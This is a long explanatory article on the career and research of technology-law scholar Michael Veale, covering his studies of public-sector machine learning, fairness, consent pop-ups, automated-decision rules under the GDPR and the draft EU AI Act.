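# Michael Veale: career, research and public work in technology law

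## Education, doctorate and academic posts

Michael Veale is Professor of Technology Law and Policy at University College London (UCL). He joined the university's Faculty of Laws in 2019 and became a full professor there in 2025. He studies what law can and cannot do about digital technology. For most of his career he has focused on machine learning, the building of software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify new cases. A tax office uses machine learning, for example, when it feeds a program its old fraud investigations and uses the result to choose which new returns to audit. The *About* page on his personal site also lists privacy-enhancing technologies among his current interests. These are, roughly, ways for organisations to compute on data without seeing it.

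Sources differ on Veale's job title. The University of Amsterdam and his own page of biographies for event organisers still list him as associate professor, the rank he held from 2021 until his promotion to professor in 2025. He is probably also still Vice-Dean (Education Innovation) at UCL. Two undated biographies, the University of Toronto's *Michael Veale* and *Michael Veale* from CPDP, a European data protection conference, list that office beside the title of professor, so he kept it after his promotion. His *About* page mentions only the professorship.

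Most of his legal work concerns the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018 and is still part of UK law in amended form. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. A spreadsheet of salaries may be personal data even without names, if someone could work out from job titles and postcodes whom each row describes. Organisations that use personal data owe duties to the people it describes, who have rights over it, such as the right to obtain a copy or to demand its erasure.

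### Degrees and early jobs

Veale took a BSc in Government and Economics at the London School of Economics and an MSc in Sustainability, Science and Policy at Maastricht University before starting a doctorate at UCL. None of his three degrees is in law. On an older personal page, he lists three early jobs. He was a data scientist at Bonsucro, which sets environmental and social standards for sugar cane. He worked at the European Commission on the governance of ageing and of the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and network connections). He was also a data governance researcher at the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, for which he wrote the case studies in a 2017 report.

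Veale's sugar-cane job matters to his later career. In *Moving to metrics*, Veale and Seixas (2015) used Bonsucro to compare two ways of writing a standard. (Rafael Seixas worked at Bonsucro.) Most sustainability standards prescribe practices, assuming that these will lead to good outcomes. Bonsucro mostly measures the outcomes themselves. To be certified, a mill entered 237 data points into an Excel calculator, which converted them into 82 criteria. Independent auditors checked the data. The mill had to meet all 16 core criteria and 80% of the total. By December 2015, Bonsucro had certified about 4% of the world's sugar-cane production by area.

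Measuring outcomes lets mills choose how to reach the target. They can adopt a better technique at once, without waiting for a committee to renegotiate the rules. Veale and Seixas also saw uses for the audited figures beyond checking whether a mill met the target. A mill could compare itself with its peers, and a lender could look at a mill's environmental record before setting the terms of a loan.

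Veale and Seixas acknowledged that outcome targets don't show a struggling mill how to improve, so the mill has to work that out itself. If the standard-setter offers guidance, mills may treat it as binding and lose the flexibility that the targets allow. Veale and Seixas found the social side of sustainability even harder to address. They called its measurement methodologically underdeveloped and noted that many people regard trying to quantify it as a political stance.

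The paper mentions machine learning only briefly, as one way to find clusters of strong and weak performers in the audit data. It is the earliest item on Veale's list of publications and, like his later work, examines what a metric captures and who can check it.

### The doctorate

By the time the sugar-cane paper came out, Veale was at UCL's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP), which is part of the engineering faculty. He did his doctorate there among engineers and policy researchers, and later became a law professor. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, a workshop paper from those years (Veale, 2017), credits funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (a UK public funder), the World Bank and the department.

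He completed his thesis, *Governing Machine Learning that Matters*, in 2019. Veale describes it in *Publications* as having two halves. The first compares European data protection law with how machine learning works in practice. The second compares academic research on fair and transparent machine learning with what public bodies do when they try to use the technology responsibly. Both halves examine rules or methods that look adequate on paper but were not quite designed for the practice they are applied to.

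The GDPR fits machine learning poorly because its rights and duties attach mainly to personal data, while machine learning produces a model, in effect a file of learned numbers that an organisation can apply to people who were never in the original data. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) observed that the GDPR does apply to the use of models, but only in some limited situations. They then looked at security research on "model inversion" attacks, in which an attacker with access to a model can sometimes recover information about the data used to train it. If a model can leak information in this way, it might itself count as personal data. That would be a considerable change, since a person's rights might then cover the model as well as the database behind it.

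With Reuben Binns and the legal scholar Jef Ausloos, Veale examined a problem within the GDPR that arises when an organisation tries to protect people by lightly de-identifying their records. If a company removes names and account numbers, it can truthfully tell a customer who asks for a copy of her data that it no longer knows which records are hers. She then loses her rights of access and erasure, yet an outsider with the right extra information may still be able to identify her. The three argued that designing for confidentiality can conflict with honouring people's rights, and that organisations need help with the trade-off.

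Some of the GDPR's requirements depend as much on design as on legal drafting. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) made this argument to researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and described the GDPR as "a law which involves heavy interaction with people and systems". A right to see one's data is of little use if the person who asked can't understand the reply. Veale's doubts about a "right to an explanation" of automated decisions also date from his doctorate. He set them out in a widely cited paper with Lilian Edwards.

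The half of the thesis on public bodies drew on fieldwork, including 27 interviews with people who worked on public-sector machine learning projects. Veale had come to the subject through a 2016 conference paper on how the values of public service fit into the procurement of machine learning systems. In a later book chapter, he and Irina Brass asked whether machine learning merely continues the long computerisation of government or poses a new kind of problem for public administration.

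Methods for "debiasing" models show how far research could be from practice. Computer scientists had devised them to stop a model's outputs from discriminating by protected characteristics, which are traits such as ethnicity or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. The methods assumed that whoever builds the model knows each person's ethnicity or sex. Veale and Binns pointed out in 2017 that this is often unrealistic, and they considered three ways to learn something about discrimination without collecting such data. The problem connects the two halves of the thesis, because stricter privacy law gives organisations a reason to avoid holding the information that the fairness methods require.

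Many academics at the time were trying to reverse-engineer government systems from outside. In his 2017 workshop paper, Veale called this useful but limited, because much of what keeps a system in check is social and can't be seen in the software. He thought that starting from the needs of the people who build and run these systems would often achieve more than outside pressure alone. This is contestable because access depends on officials' goodwill, and a body with something to hide has little reason to take part.

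### The main collaborators

Veale wrote much of this work with others, and he worked with some of them again later in his career. Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, was at the University of Strathclyde when she and Veale published *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), which warned against relying on explanations as a remedy. They wrote four papers together in 2017 and 2018, including the one with Binns, and Veale has a chapter in a 2026 textbook that Edwards co-edited.

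Reuben Binns, a researcher affiliated with computer science at the University of Oxford, is Veale's most frequent co-author in the group. They co-wrote ten papers between 2017 and 2023, ranging from experiments on how people react to automated decisions to close readings of the GDPR.

After his doctorate, Veale began working with Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They wrote an early analysis of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, while it was still a proposal. They also wrote a legal study of real-time bidding, the automated auctions of advertising space that send data about a web user to many possible bidders as a page loads.

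### UCL Laws and posts elsewhere

Towards the end of his doctorate, Veale became Digital Charter Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The fellowship also placed him in the government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. It overlapped with his first job in the law faculty. *Michael Veale, Advisory Council*, a biography from the UK campaign group Foxglove, lists him as both Digital Charter Fellow and Lecturer in Digital Rights and Regulation. He began the lectureship in 2019, the year of his thesis, and became associate professor in 2021 and professor in 2025. He mainly teaches internet law and the law of privacy and data.

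Veale currently holds two posts outside UCL. He is a fellow of the Institute for Information Law (IViR) at the University of Amsterdam, which he lists alongside his UCL chair, and a visiting professor in the University of Toronto's law faculty. He has also had ties with Pennsylvania State University's PILOT Lab and New York University's Stern School of Business, but these are harder to date.

Veale held three other affiliations around the time of his doctorate. Open Rights Group's biography *Michael Veale*, written when he was still a researcher in public-sector machine learning, lists him as an honorary research fellow at Birmingham Law School, a fellow of the Centre for Public Impact and a visiting researcher at the BBC's DataLab. His recent biographies mention none of these positions.

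### Certification, from sugar to software

In 2022 Veale returned to the subject of his first paper, this time writing with Kira Matus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In 2015 he and Seixas had borrowed her definitions, in which a standard is a list of criteria, certification is checking that something meets them, and a label tells buyers about qualities they often cannot see for themselves.

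When *Certification Systems for Machine Learning* (Matus and Veale, 2022) appeared, the most prominent efforts to certify machine learning systems came from bodies that write networking standards, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The paper argued that networking standards were the wrong model to copy. They largely enforce themselves, because a device that ignores the Wi-Fi standard will not connect and nobody will buy it. Machine learning standards do not, because a model will run perfectly well even if its makers gathered the training data improperly. Companies therefore have no technical need to conform, and any pressure to do so has to come from somewhere else.

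Sustainability certification has always had to deal with qualities that buyers cannot check, such as how a sugar mill treated its workers. Economists call these "credence properties" because buyers have to take them on trust. For machine learning, Matus and Veale gave the examples of how a developer collected its data and how much carbon the training of a model emitted. They also found that production in both fields is split among many separate firms and workers, with unequal gains between the centre of the chain and its edges. They offered the experience of commodity certification as a guide for new schemes, including the EU's AI Act.

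The comparison is persuasive about why machine learning would need outside checking, but less reassuring about whether the checking would work. Bonsucro could set detailed targets because it dealt with a single crop, and in the 2015 paper Veale and Seixas found it hard to imagine one standard setting such targets for several crops in different climates. Machine learning is at least as varied, since tax offices, prisons and advertisers use the same techniques. The qualities that people most want certified, such as fairness, also resemble the social side of sustainability, which Bonsucro's metrics handled worst.

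Certification is only one of the available tools. In a 2023 review, Veale, Matus and Robert Gorwa discussed standards alongside ethics councils, contracts and licences, international agreements, and domestic laws with effects abroad. They urged researchers to ask who benefits from each arrangement.

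## Studies of how people build and meet automated systems

The 27 interviews that Veale used in his thesis took place in late 2016. He published the results with Max Van Kleek, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and Binns in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018). Computer scientists were then developing tools to make models less discriminatory or easier to understand, and the three wanted to know whether those tools would be useful in a working government office. Their interviewees built, bought or managed decision support systems for tax, policing, child protection, prisons and emergency response. These systems informed human decisions but did not replace them.

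### The 27 interviews

No government body seemed to have a reliable list of such projects, so the researchers found people through freedom of information requests, news databases and tips from earlier interviewees. They interviewed practitioners in five countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They withheld the countries' names to protect the interviewees, saying only that the United States was not among them. One interviewer spoke to each person for 40 to 60 minutes and took notes instead of recording, because public bodies often forbid recordings of staff who aren't official spokespeople and people talk less freely when recorded.

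This is a good way to discover problems that nobody has written about, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are, because people with an embarrassing project had little reason to volunteer. The accounts also come from the builders' side, and the researchers did not check them against the models' results.

Several interviewees had chosen simpler models than they could have built. Two tax agencies had staff who could build neural networks, which are powerful but hard to interpret. These staff often decided against them because colleagues trusted a system more when they could see its logic. A contractor for a big-city police force went further when building a score for gang members' risk of knife crime. After agreeing with the police on a target of about 75% accuracy, the contractor cut 18,000 variables to 200, then 20, then 8. How much clearer this made the model is debatable. It was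 a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and an officer can read a list of eight inputs without knowing what the trees do with them.

Accuracy was hard to explain. A modeller at a regional police force was predicting where cars would crash, using 40 million records, very few of which were crashes. Senior managers were delighted with the accuracy of almost 100%. But accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, including millions of easy predictions that no crash will happen. The modeller cared about precision, the share of alerts that are right, which was only 20%.

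Some illustrative figures show how both numbers can be true. Suppose that 4,000 of the 40 million records are crashes, and that the model raises 5,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are right. Its 4,000 false alarms and 3,000 missed crashes make 7,000 mistakes in 40 million, or 99.98% accuracy. A useless program that never predicted a crash would make only 4,000 mistakes and score 99.99%. Yet 20% precision isn't bad here, because an alert has a 1 in 5 chance of being a crash, while a record picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The modeller found that managers understood one kind of statement, that there was a one-in-five chance of an accident here tomorrow.

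The interviews suggested that officials varied in how readily they followed these systems, although critics often worry about blind obedience. At a justice ministry, a modeller who helped allocate prison courses said that staff might use the output only when it matched their intuition. In one country, police helicopter pilots disliked following a model's directions because they were used to choosing their own routes. Motorcycle officers were happy to follow theirs because it sent them from one likely arrest to the next. Veale and colleagues identified a problem for fairness research: if officials override a model more often for some groups than for others, their decisions may discriminate even when the model does not.

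Tax officials worried that their own staff might game a model. One analytics lead told auditors what a model was predicting and for which kinds of business, but withheld the risk indicators for each case, because auditors who knew them might chase the indicators and ignore the model's output. Incentives were also a problem, because the fraud auditors find becomes data for the next model. An auditor whose pay depends on the fraud uncovered might spot a small case and wait for it to grow. In his earlier workshop paper, Veale noted that most fears about gaming were pre-emptive, not based on experience with working systems. Gaming by staff is therefore a plausible risk that the interviews did not document.

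The clearest failure was in predicting human trafficking. The force with the crash model had hardly any reports of trafficking until a tip-off led someone to investigate car washes. Once those cases entered the data, the model predicted trafficking at car washes and nowhere else. The modeller said they had in effect built a model of where car washes are. The data recorded where police had looked, so the model could not usefully predict trafficking in places they had never checked. Its predictions about car washes may still have been right, since trafficking is a real problem in that trade.

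The same modeller described a smaller problem with missing-persons data. One woman called the police whenever her child was out after 10pm, and the child was usually fine half an hour later. Her calls made it look as if children always went missing at 10pm, so the modeller had to remove her from the data by hand. Three of the study's most memorable examples (the crashes, the car washes and the 10pm calls) come from this one person at one police force.

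Acting on a prediction can also change the data behind the next one. In another large city, police patrolled the areas that a model rated as most at risk, and crime moved or dispersed. The project's police lead said the probability of being correct "just tanked" in the first four weeks. It was unclear whether criminals were reacting to the patrols or officers had dealt with the easiest cases. The team began updating the model every two or three weeks and added records of where officers had gone and what they had done. By the third update, the predictions were improving.

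Most methods for removing bias assume that the patterns in the data don't change. If they do, a model that passes a fairness test could fail it months later. Veale and colleagues suggested better communication between the people who collect data and the people who model it, and software that detects when data have shifted. They expected both to be difficult, since an officer who starts checking car washes, for example, may not know that a trafficking model exists.

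These interviews are now ten years old, and the choice between random forests and neural networks is dated. The car-wash problem is probably less dated, because it comes from how officials gather records and would arise with any analysis software.

### Fairness without sensitive data

Interviewees mostly tried to prevent discrimination by controlling what went into a model. None described using a protected characteristic where the law forbade it, and some avoided characteristics they could lawfully have used. The justice ministry's modeller left out race even though a senior foreign academic had asked why the ministry wasn't using such a strong predictor. One reason was that the ministry's data recorded convictions rather than offences. If police and courts are quicker to convict members of one group, a model built on convictions will rate that group as more dangerous than it is.

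Leaving a characteristic out of a model doesn't always remove its influence, because other data can stand in for it. The ministry also excluded home location, as a proxy for social deprivation. Organisations need data on ethnicity to check whether such precautions work, and many don't have it. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) named six fairness toolkits, from Microsoft, Google, IBM and others, that all required demographic data. The problem remained when *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* came out, after ChatGPT's release.

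*Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, a page by the UK campaign group Privacy International, summarises three proposals that Veale and Binns made in 2017. One is to have a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. For example, a lender would keep no record of its customers' ethnicity, and the third party would use its own records to check the lender's decisions for discrimination. Veale later co-wrote a paper that listed the drawbacks of this approach. Customers must give sensitive information to a body that hackers might attack, and the lender must show that body its model, which it may regard as a trade secret.

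Organisations could also pool their knowledge on an online platform, either an open one like Wikipedia or one where a charity or regulator checks the entries. A police force planning a trafficking model could then read about the car washes before making the same mistake. But this would only work if organisations admitted their mistakes, and the interviewees' employers were nervous about bad press.

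The remaining proposal suits cases where the characteristics are hard to obtain, such as a system that assesses people using sensors in a public place. Analysts would use unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabelled data, to see which features cluster together. A cluster might suggest that the system treats some group differently, but it cannot confirm who is in the group, so this method produces hypotheses to check by other means.

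*Blind Justice* (2018), which Veale co-wrote with Kilbertus, Gascón and others, offered a cryptographic alternative to the trusted third party. For example, a bank may want to prove to a regulator that its loan model treats men and women alike, without either of them learning any customer's sex. The customer's browser codes her sex as 1 and picks a random number, say 734. It sends 734 to the regulator and 1 − 734, or −733, to the bank. Each number is meaningless alone, but the two add up to 1. (The real scheme draws from 2<sup>64</sup> possible values and wraps round, so even the size of a number reveals nothing.) The bank and the regulator then use secure multi-party computation, a joint calculation on their two sets of numbers that reveals only whether the model passes.

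The test compares the rates at which the model approves each group. For example, if it approved 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio would be 75%, and the model would fail a rule that requires at least 80%. The software checks an approximation of this rule. When a model passes, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint of it. A customer who is later refused a loan can ask the regulator to check whether the certified model would have given the same answer, which guards against a bank getting one model certified and using another.

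Kilbertus and colleagues tried the method on five real datasets, the largest with about 65,000 records. On a laptop, checking a model took less than a second, and training a fair one took between one and 111 minutes. The method worked poorly on the COMPAS data on US defendants, which included seven sensitive characteristics, because the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction.

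So the calculation is practical for fairly simple models, at least on datasets of this size. But the scheme protects nobody if the bank and the regulator pool their numbers, and it needs a regulator with the staff and the legal duty to take part. Customers must also be willing to enter their ethnicity or sex truthfully into software they cannot inspect. Equal approval rates are only one of several definitions of fairness that the paper lists.

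### How people judge automated decisions

The interview study barely covers the public, but Veale also worked with Binns and others on experiments about how people judge automated decisions and the explanations that come with them. European law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of some automated decisions, although lawyers dispute how far this right extends. Computer scientists had several ways to produce such information but little evidence of what ordinary people would think of it.

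Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for instance by refusing a loan or a promotion. They then explained each decision in one of four ways:

- how much each factor had counted for or against the person
- how far each factor would have had to change to reverse the decision
- a similar person from the past (Sarah doesn't get the cheapest car insurance because Claire, who drove much as she does, had an accident)
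- statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation

Participants rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

Nineteen people took part in the laboratory study, thinking aloud as they went. Some objected to the idea of judging a person by statistics about others, and the paper's title quotes one of them. Others were satisfied if the explanation gave the person something they could act on. One participant thought it was right to refuse a loan but tell the applicant that a smaller request would have succeeded.

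Two online experiments differed on whether the style of explanation affects how just people find a decision. In one, 325 people were split into five groups. Four groups each saw one style of explanation across 12 cases, and the fifth saw none. The style made almost no difference to how just people found the decisions. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. They rated the comparison with a similar past customer as less fair than the explanation of what would have had to change for a different decision.

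The larger experiment is probably more realistic, since a person who is refused a loan normally gets one explanation from one lender. If so, a regulator would not make decisions feel fairer by prescribing a particular style of explanation. Binns and colleagues pointed out, however, that someone who applies to several lenders may well compare their explanations. They suspected that people who see the same style repeatedly stop noticing it and focus on the facts of the case.

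Participants seemed to apply much the same ideas of justice to computers as to people. Those who thought a process was fair also tended to think the outcome was deserved, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. A 2001 review of research on justice in organisations had found a correlation of 0.48.

None of the participants had anything at stake. The decisions were invented and always went against the applicant, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model. The samples weren't representative of the UK population. A more basic problem is that the study measured whether a decision felt just. Binns and colleagues warned that a style of explanation could raise the ratings by playing on people's biases, and an organisation with an unfair model would have good reason to choose that style.

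### Consent pop-ups

Most people meet data protection law as a pop-up asking them to accept cookies. Many websites rent these pop-ups from outside firms, whose software displays the question and passes the answer to advertisers. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), including Veale, examined the five most common providers. The team was based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Dark patterns" are designs that steer users towards a choice that suits the company.

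In September 2019 the researchers ran a program over the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. It was able to read pop-ups from the five providers on 680 of these sites. The team tested each pop-up against three conditions drawn from European law: users had to consent by a clear act, such as clicking a button; rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything; and no optional box could be ticked in advance.

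Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three conditions. Almost a third treated actions such as scrolling or merely visiting the page as consent. Half had no button to reject everything, and 56% ticked optional boxes in advance. The median list of companies that might receive the data had 315 names.

The 11.8% covers only those of the top 10,000 sites that used the five big providers, so it leaves out sites with home-made pop-ups or none. More of the sites it covers would have failed a closer inspection, because the program counted clicks and ticked boxes but couldn't judge whether the wording was clear or whether a bright "accept" button drew the eye. The results also depended heavily on the provider. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used QuantCast and none used Crownpeak. The researchers therefore urged regulators to target the handful of providers, whose designs reach hundreds of sites.

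They also tested how much the design affects consent. Forty people installed a browser extension that added pop-ups, in eight designs, to the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Using a pop-up that blocked the page instead of a banner across it did not raise the rate of consent, but people ignored the banner 106 times and the blocking pop-up 28 times.

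Participants went no further than the first page in 93% of interactions. They consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies, the kind of specific consent the GDPR calls for, in only 17 of 1,280 cases. Afterwards, 25 of the 40 participants said their answers had not fully matched what they wanted.

The participants all lived in the United States, because real European pop-ups would have interfered with the experimental ones. They were mostly young and university-educated, and many came through a computer science mailing list. We can't infer the exact effect on European web users from forty such people. But each person saw every design several times, so the comparison between designs doesn't depend on differences between people, and larger studies had similar results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes experiments with more than 80,000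 users, in which highlighting and preselecting options strongly influenced what people chose. It also cites an inspection of 300 news sites that found dark patterns on 297.

Regulators eventually fined Google €150 million for hiding the reject option behind the first layer of its pop-up, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023), a paper on a tool that automates this kind of survey. Lawmakers did not change the GDPR's own rules on consent. But according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, the research on pop-ups had some influence on a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, which explicitly restricts dark patterns.

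## Legal analysis of automated decisions and the AI Act

Much of Veale's legal work deals with what Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. This provision restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The standard example is an online lender whose software refuses a loan before any employee has seen the application. The lender can do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

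### The right to an explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), two Oxford researchers, told computer scientists that the GDPR might force them to overhaul their standard techniques. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, they argued that the law would in effect let people demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them, an idea the press took up. They pointed to Articles 13 and 14, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a person could ask which features mattered most.

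In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubted that the GDPR gave people a firm right to an explanation, or that such a right would help them much. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71. Recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but don't normally create duties of their own. Article 22 lists the other safeguards but leaves out explanation. It would also be odd for the right to arise mainly after a person had consented to the automated decision and so given up the power to stop it.

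Article 22 also covers very few systems, because most of the software that worries people, including the systems in Veale's interviews with public officials, advises a human who makes the decision. In a well-known example, ProPublica found racial bias in 2016 in the risk scores that American judges see. Those scores were at least nominally advisory, so a European defendant in the same position could not have relied on Article 22.

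Even a fully automated system may fall outside it if the system's decisions don't significantly affect the person concerned. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, tested 2,184 racially associated names to see which adverts Google delivered with them. On one of two websites, a name associated with black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. No human picked the adverts, but it is hard to argue that one advert significantly affects a reader who can ignore it, even if the pattern stigmatises a whole group. Edwards and Veale also noted that Sweeney's best claim to an explanation depended on showing that the system had used her race, which she would have needed an explanation to find out.

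They had more hope for Article 15, which lets people ask for the same information about the logic when they request their data. A version of this right had existed since 1995, but hardly anyone had used it, probably because companies could claim trade secrecy. Some systems are also very hard to explain. LinkedIn claimed to hold over 100,000 variables on each user, many with no everyday meaning. People who think an automated decision about them was wrong are also more likely than average to have unusual data, so their cases are among the hardest to explain.

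The more important objection is that an explanation may be the wrong remedy. Mario Costeja González, who won the "right to be forgotten" case against Google in 2014, wanted an old story about his debts to stop appearing under his name and had no apparent interest in why the search engine ranked it first. In their 2018 follow-up, Edwards and Veale added that bias may show up only when someone compares the results for all users, which an individual challenge never does. They observed that few people other than journalists and insiders made effective use of their existing rights to see their data. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which explanations become a formality that protects the company, like cookie consent.

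Edwards and Veale preferred to put duties on the people who build systems. The GDPR requires organisations to design data protection into their software and to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, it must consult the regulator, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale also wanted campaign groups to be able to bring complaints without first finding a victim to represent, an option that the GDPR leaves to each country. They suggested secure depositories where these groups and other outsiders could inspect models and data. They acknowledged that organisations need not publish their impact assessments, that regulators lack money and technical staff, and that the exercise could end in more form-filling.

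The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right to an explanation later in 2017. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. On that reading, the words about logic amount to a right to an explanation, whether or not the recital is binding.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took a similar view in 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given the customer a poor automated rating. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be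 appropriate for the firm to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the information it wants to protect to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

So Goodman and Flaxman were closer to right about the law than they seemed in 2017, although the right in this case came from Article 15. The ruling also fits Edwards and Veale's views fairly well, since they had thought Article 15 the more useful route and had found explanations of what would have changed the result to be among the promising kinds. The case also illustrates their point about the burden on individuals, because the customer had already won a final decision that the firm had broken the GDPR and then had to go back to court to have it enforced. An explanation of one rating also can't reveal whether the firm rates some groups unfairly.

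### Decisions made in several stages

Dun & Bradstreet produced the rating, but the mobile operator refused the contract. Binns and Veale had looked at this kind of arrangement in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). Article 22 is easiest to apply to a single decision at a single moment, but many organisations decide in stages, only some of them automated. The paper identified five complications, which a job application can illustrate. Suppose 1,000 people apply, software rejects 800, and recruiters read the remaining 200 applications and hire one person.

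- Automation can be selective. The employer can truthfully say that recruiters read applications carefully, but 800 people never had a human reader.
- It is unclear where the decision lies. It could be the software's score, the cut-off at 200 or the job offer.
- It is unclear whether potential effects count as significant. The score could have cost any of the 1,000 the job, but it actually did so for 800. If only actual effects count, the people on the shortlist can't use Article 22 to challenge the score.
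- An early stage can foreclose a later one. If the software has marked someone as suitable only for junior posts, a recruiter may interview her with great care and still have no senior post to offer.
- Attention to the final step can hide the earlier ones. The score might come from another firm's personality test, which nobody would examine if the argument were all about the recruiter.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which had scored a person to whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Under that view, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA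 would not have had to.

By the same reasoning, a personality-testing firm could be making Article 22 decisions about job applicants if employers rely strongly on its scores. That largely answers Binns and Veale's worry about upstream profiling. But "strongly" is a matter of degree, so an employer that combines the score with a quick look at each CV can't know in advance whether its reliance on the score is strong enough to count. The Court also didn't have to decide whether people who pass an automated sift have the same protection as people who don't.

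In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. In the example, a British employer could let software reject the 800 without their consent if it offered them these safeguards.

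The new UK rules define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which should stop employers from avoiding the rules by adding a token human. They also require organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling. But someone still has to identify the decision before asking whether a human was meaningfully involved in it, so most of the 2021 complications remain. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

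### Models as personal data

Edwards and Veale had also considered whether people could use the right of erasure against a model. Removing one person's data would rarely change a model trained on data from thousands of people, and retraining is expensive. The right would be much stronger if the model itself were personal data. Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in 2018 that it might be when attackers can recover training data from it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted a similar position. Neither the 2018 paper nor the Board's opinion treats every model trained on personal data as personal data, but the Board said regulators can't assume such a model is anonymous. They must decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or through ordinary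 queries, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators may in some cases order the developer to delete it.

### The draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. Under this approach, which the EU uses for lifts and toys, the law sets general requirements, and manufacturers check their own products against them, add a CE mark, and can then sell them across the EU. The draft applied this method to "high-risk" AI systems, including those for hiring, education, policing and welfare benefits. It also banned a few practices, imposed some disclosure duties and placed no obligations on most other software.

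An advantage of this approach is that it puts duties on developers before anyone comes to harm, as Edwards and Veale had wanted. But legal requirements such as "representative" data are too vague for an engineer to build to. In practice, firms would follow technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations that the draft never named. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to have complied with the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore thought the real rule-making would happen in these two bodies.

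For toys, this system produces separate standards for products such as trampolines and chemistry sets. For AI, it would mean asking standards organisations with no experience of fundamental rights to settle questions about discrimination. Consumer groups struggle to take part in these organisations' work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards they produce. The paper also warned that courts might find that the EU had unlawfully delegated its powers to private bodies.

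Under the draft AI Act, hardly anyone outside a firm would check its work. The draft set out detailed rules for independent inspectors but required them only for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and only until standards for those systems existed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the inspectors might never be needed.

Enforcement would fall to market surveillance authorities, which take dangerous products off the market. Under the draft, they would also be expected to look for fake videos on social networks and scrutinise automated welfare systems. The Commission estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 extra staff, which the paper called "dangerously optimistic". The paper also objected that people affected by an AI system had no right to complain to these authorities or to sue under the Act. Veale had warned against relying on individual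 rights, but complaints under data protection law had produced landmark rulings when regulators were reluctant to act, and the paper argued that the Act should allow similar pressure from the public. It cited the EU's timber rules, which oblige authorities to accept well-founded concerns from campaign groups.

The paper argued that the draft Act might prevent member states from restricting AI systems on which the Act itself placed no duties. When the EU fully harmonises a field, member states can't add stricter rules of their own. The draft imposed duties mainly on high-risk systems, but the stated scope of its harmonisation covered all AI systems, defined broadly enough to include features of most software. A country might therefore be unable to limit the carbon footprint of AI products, for example.

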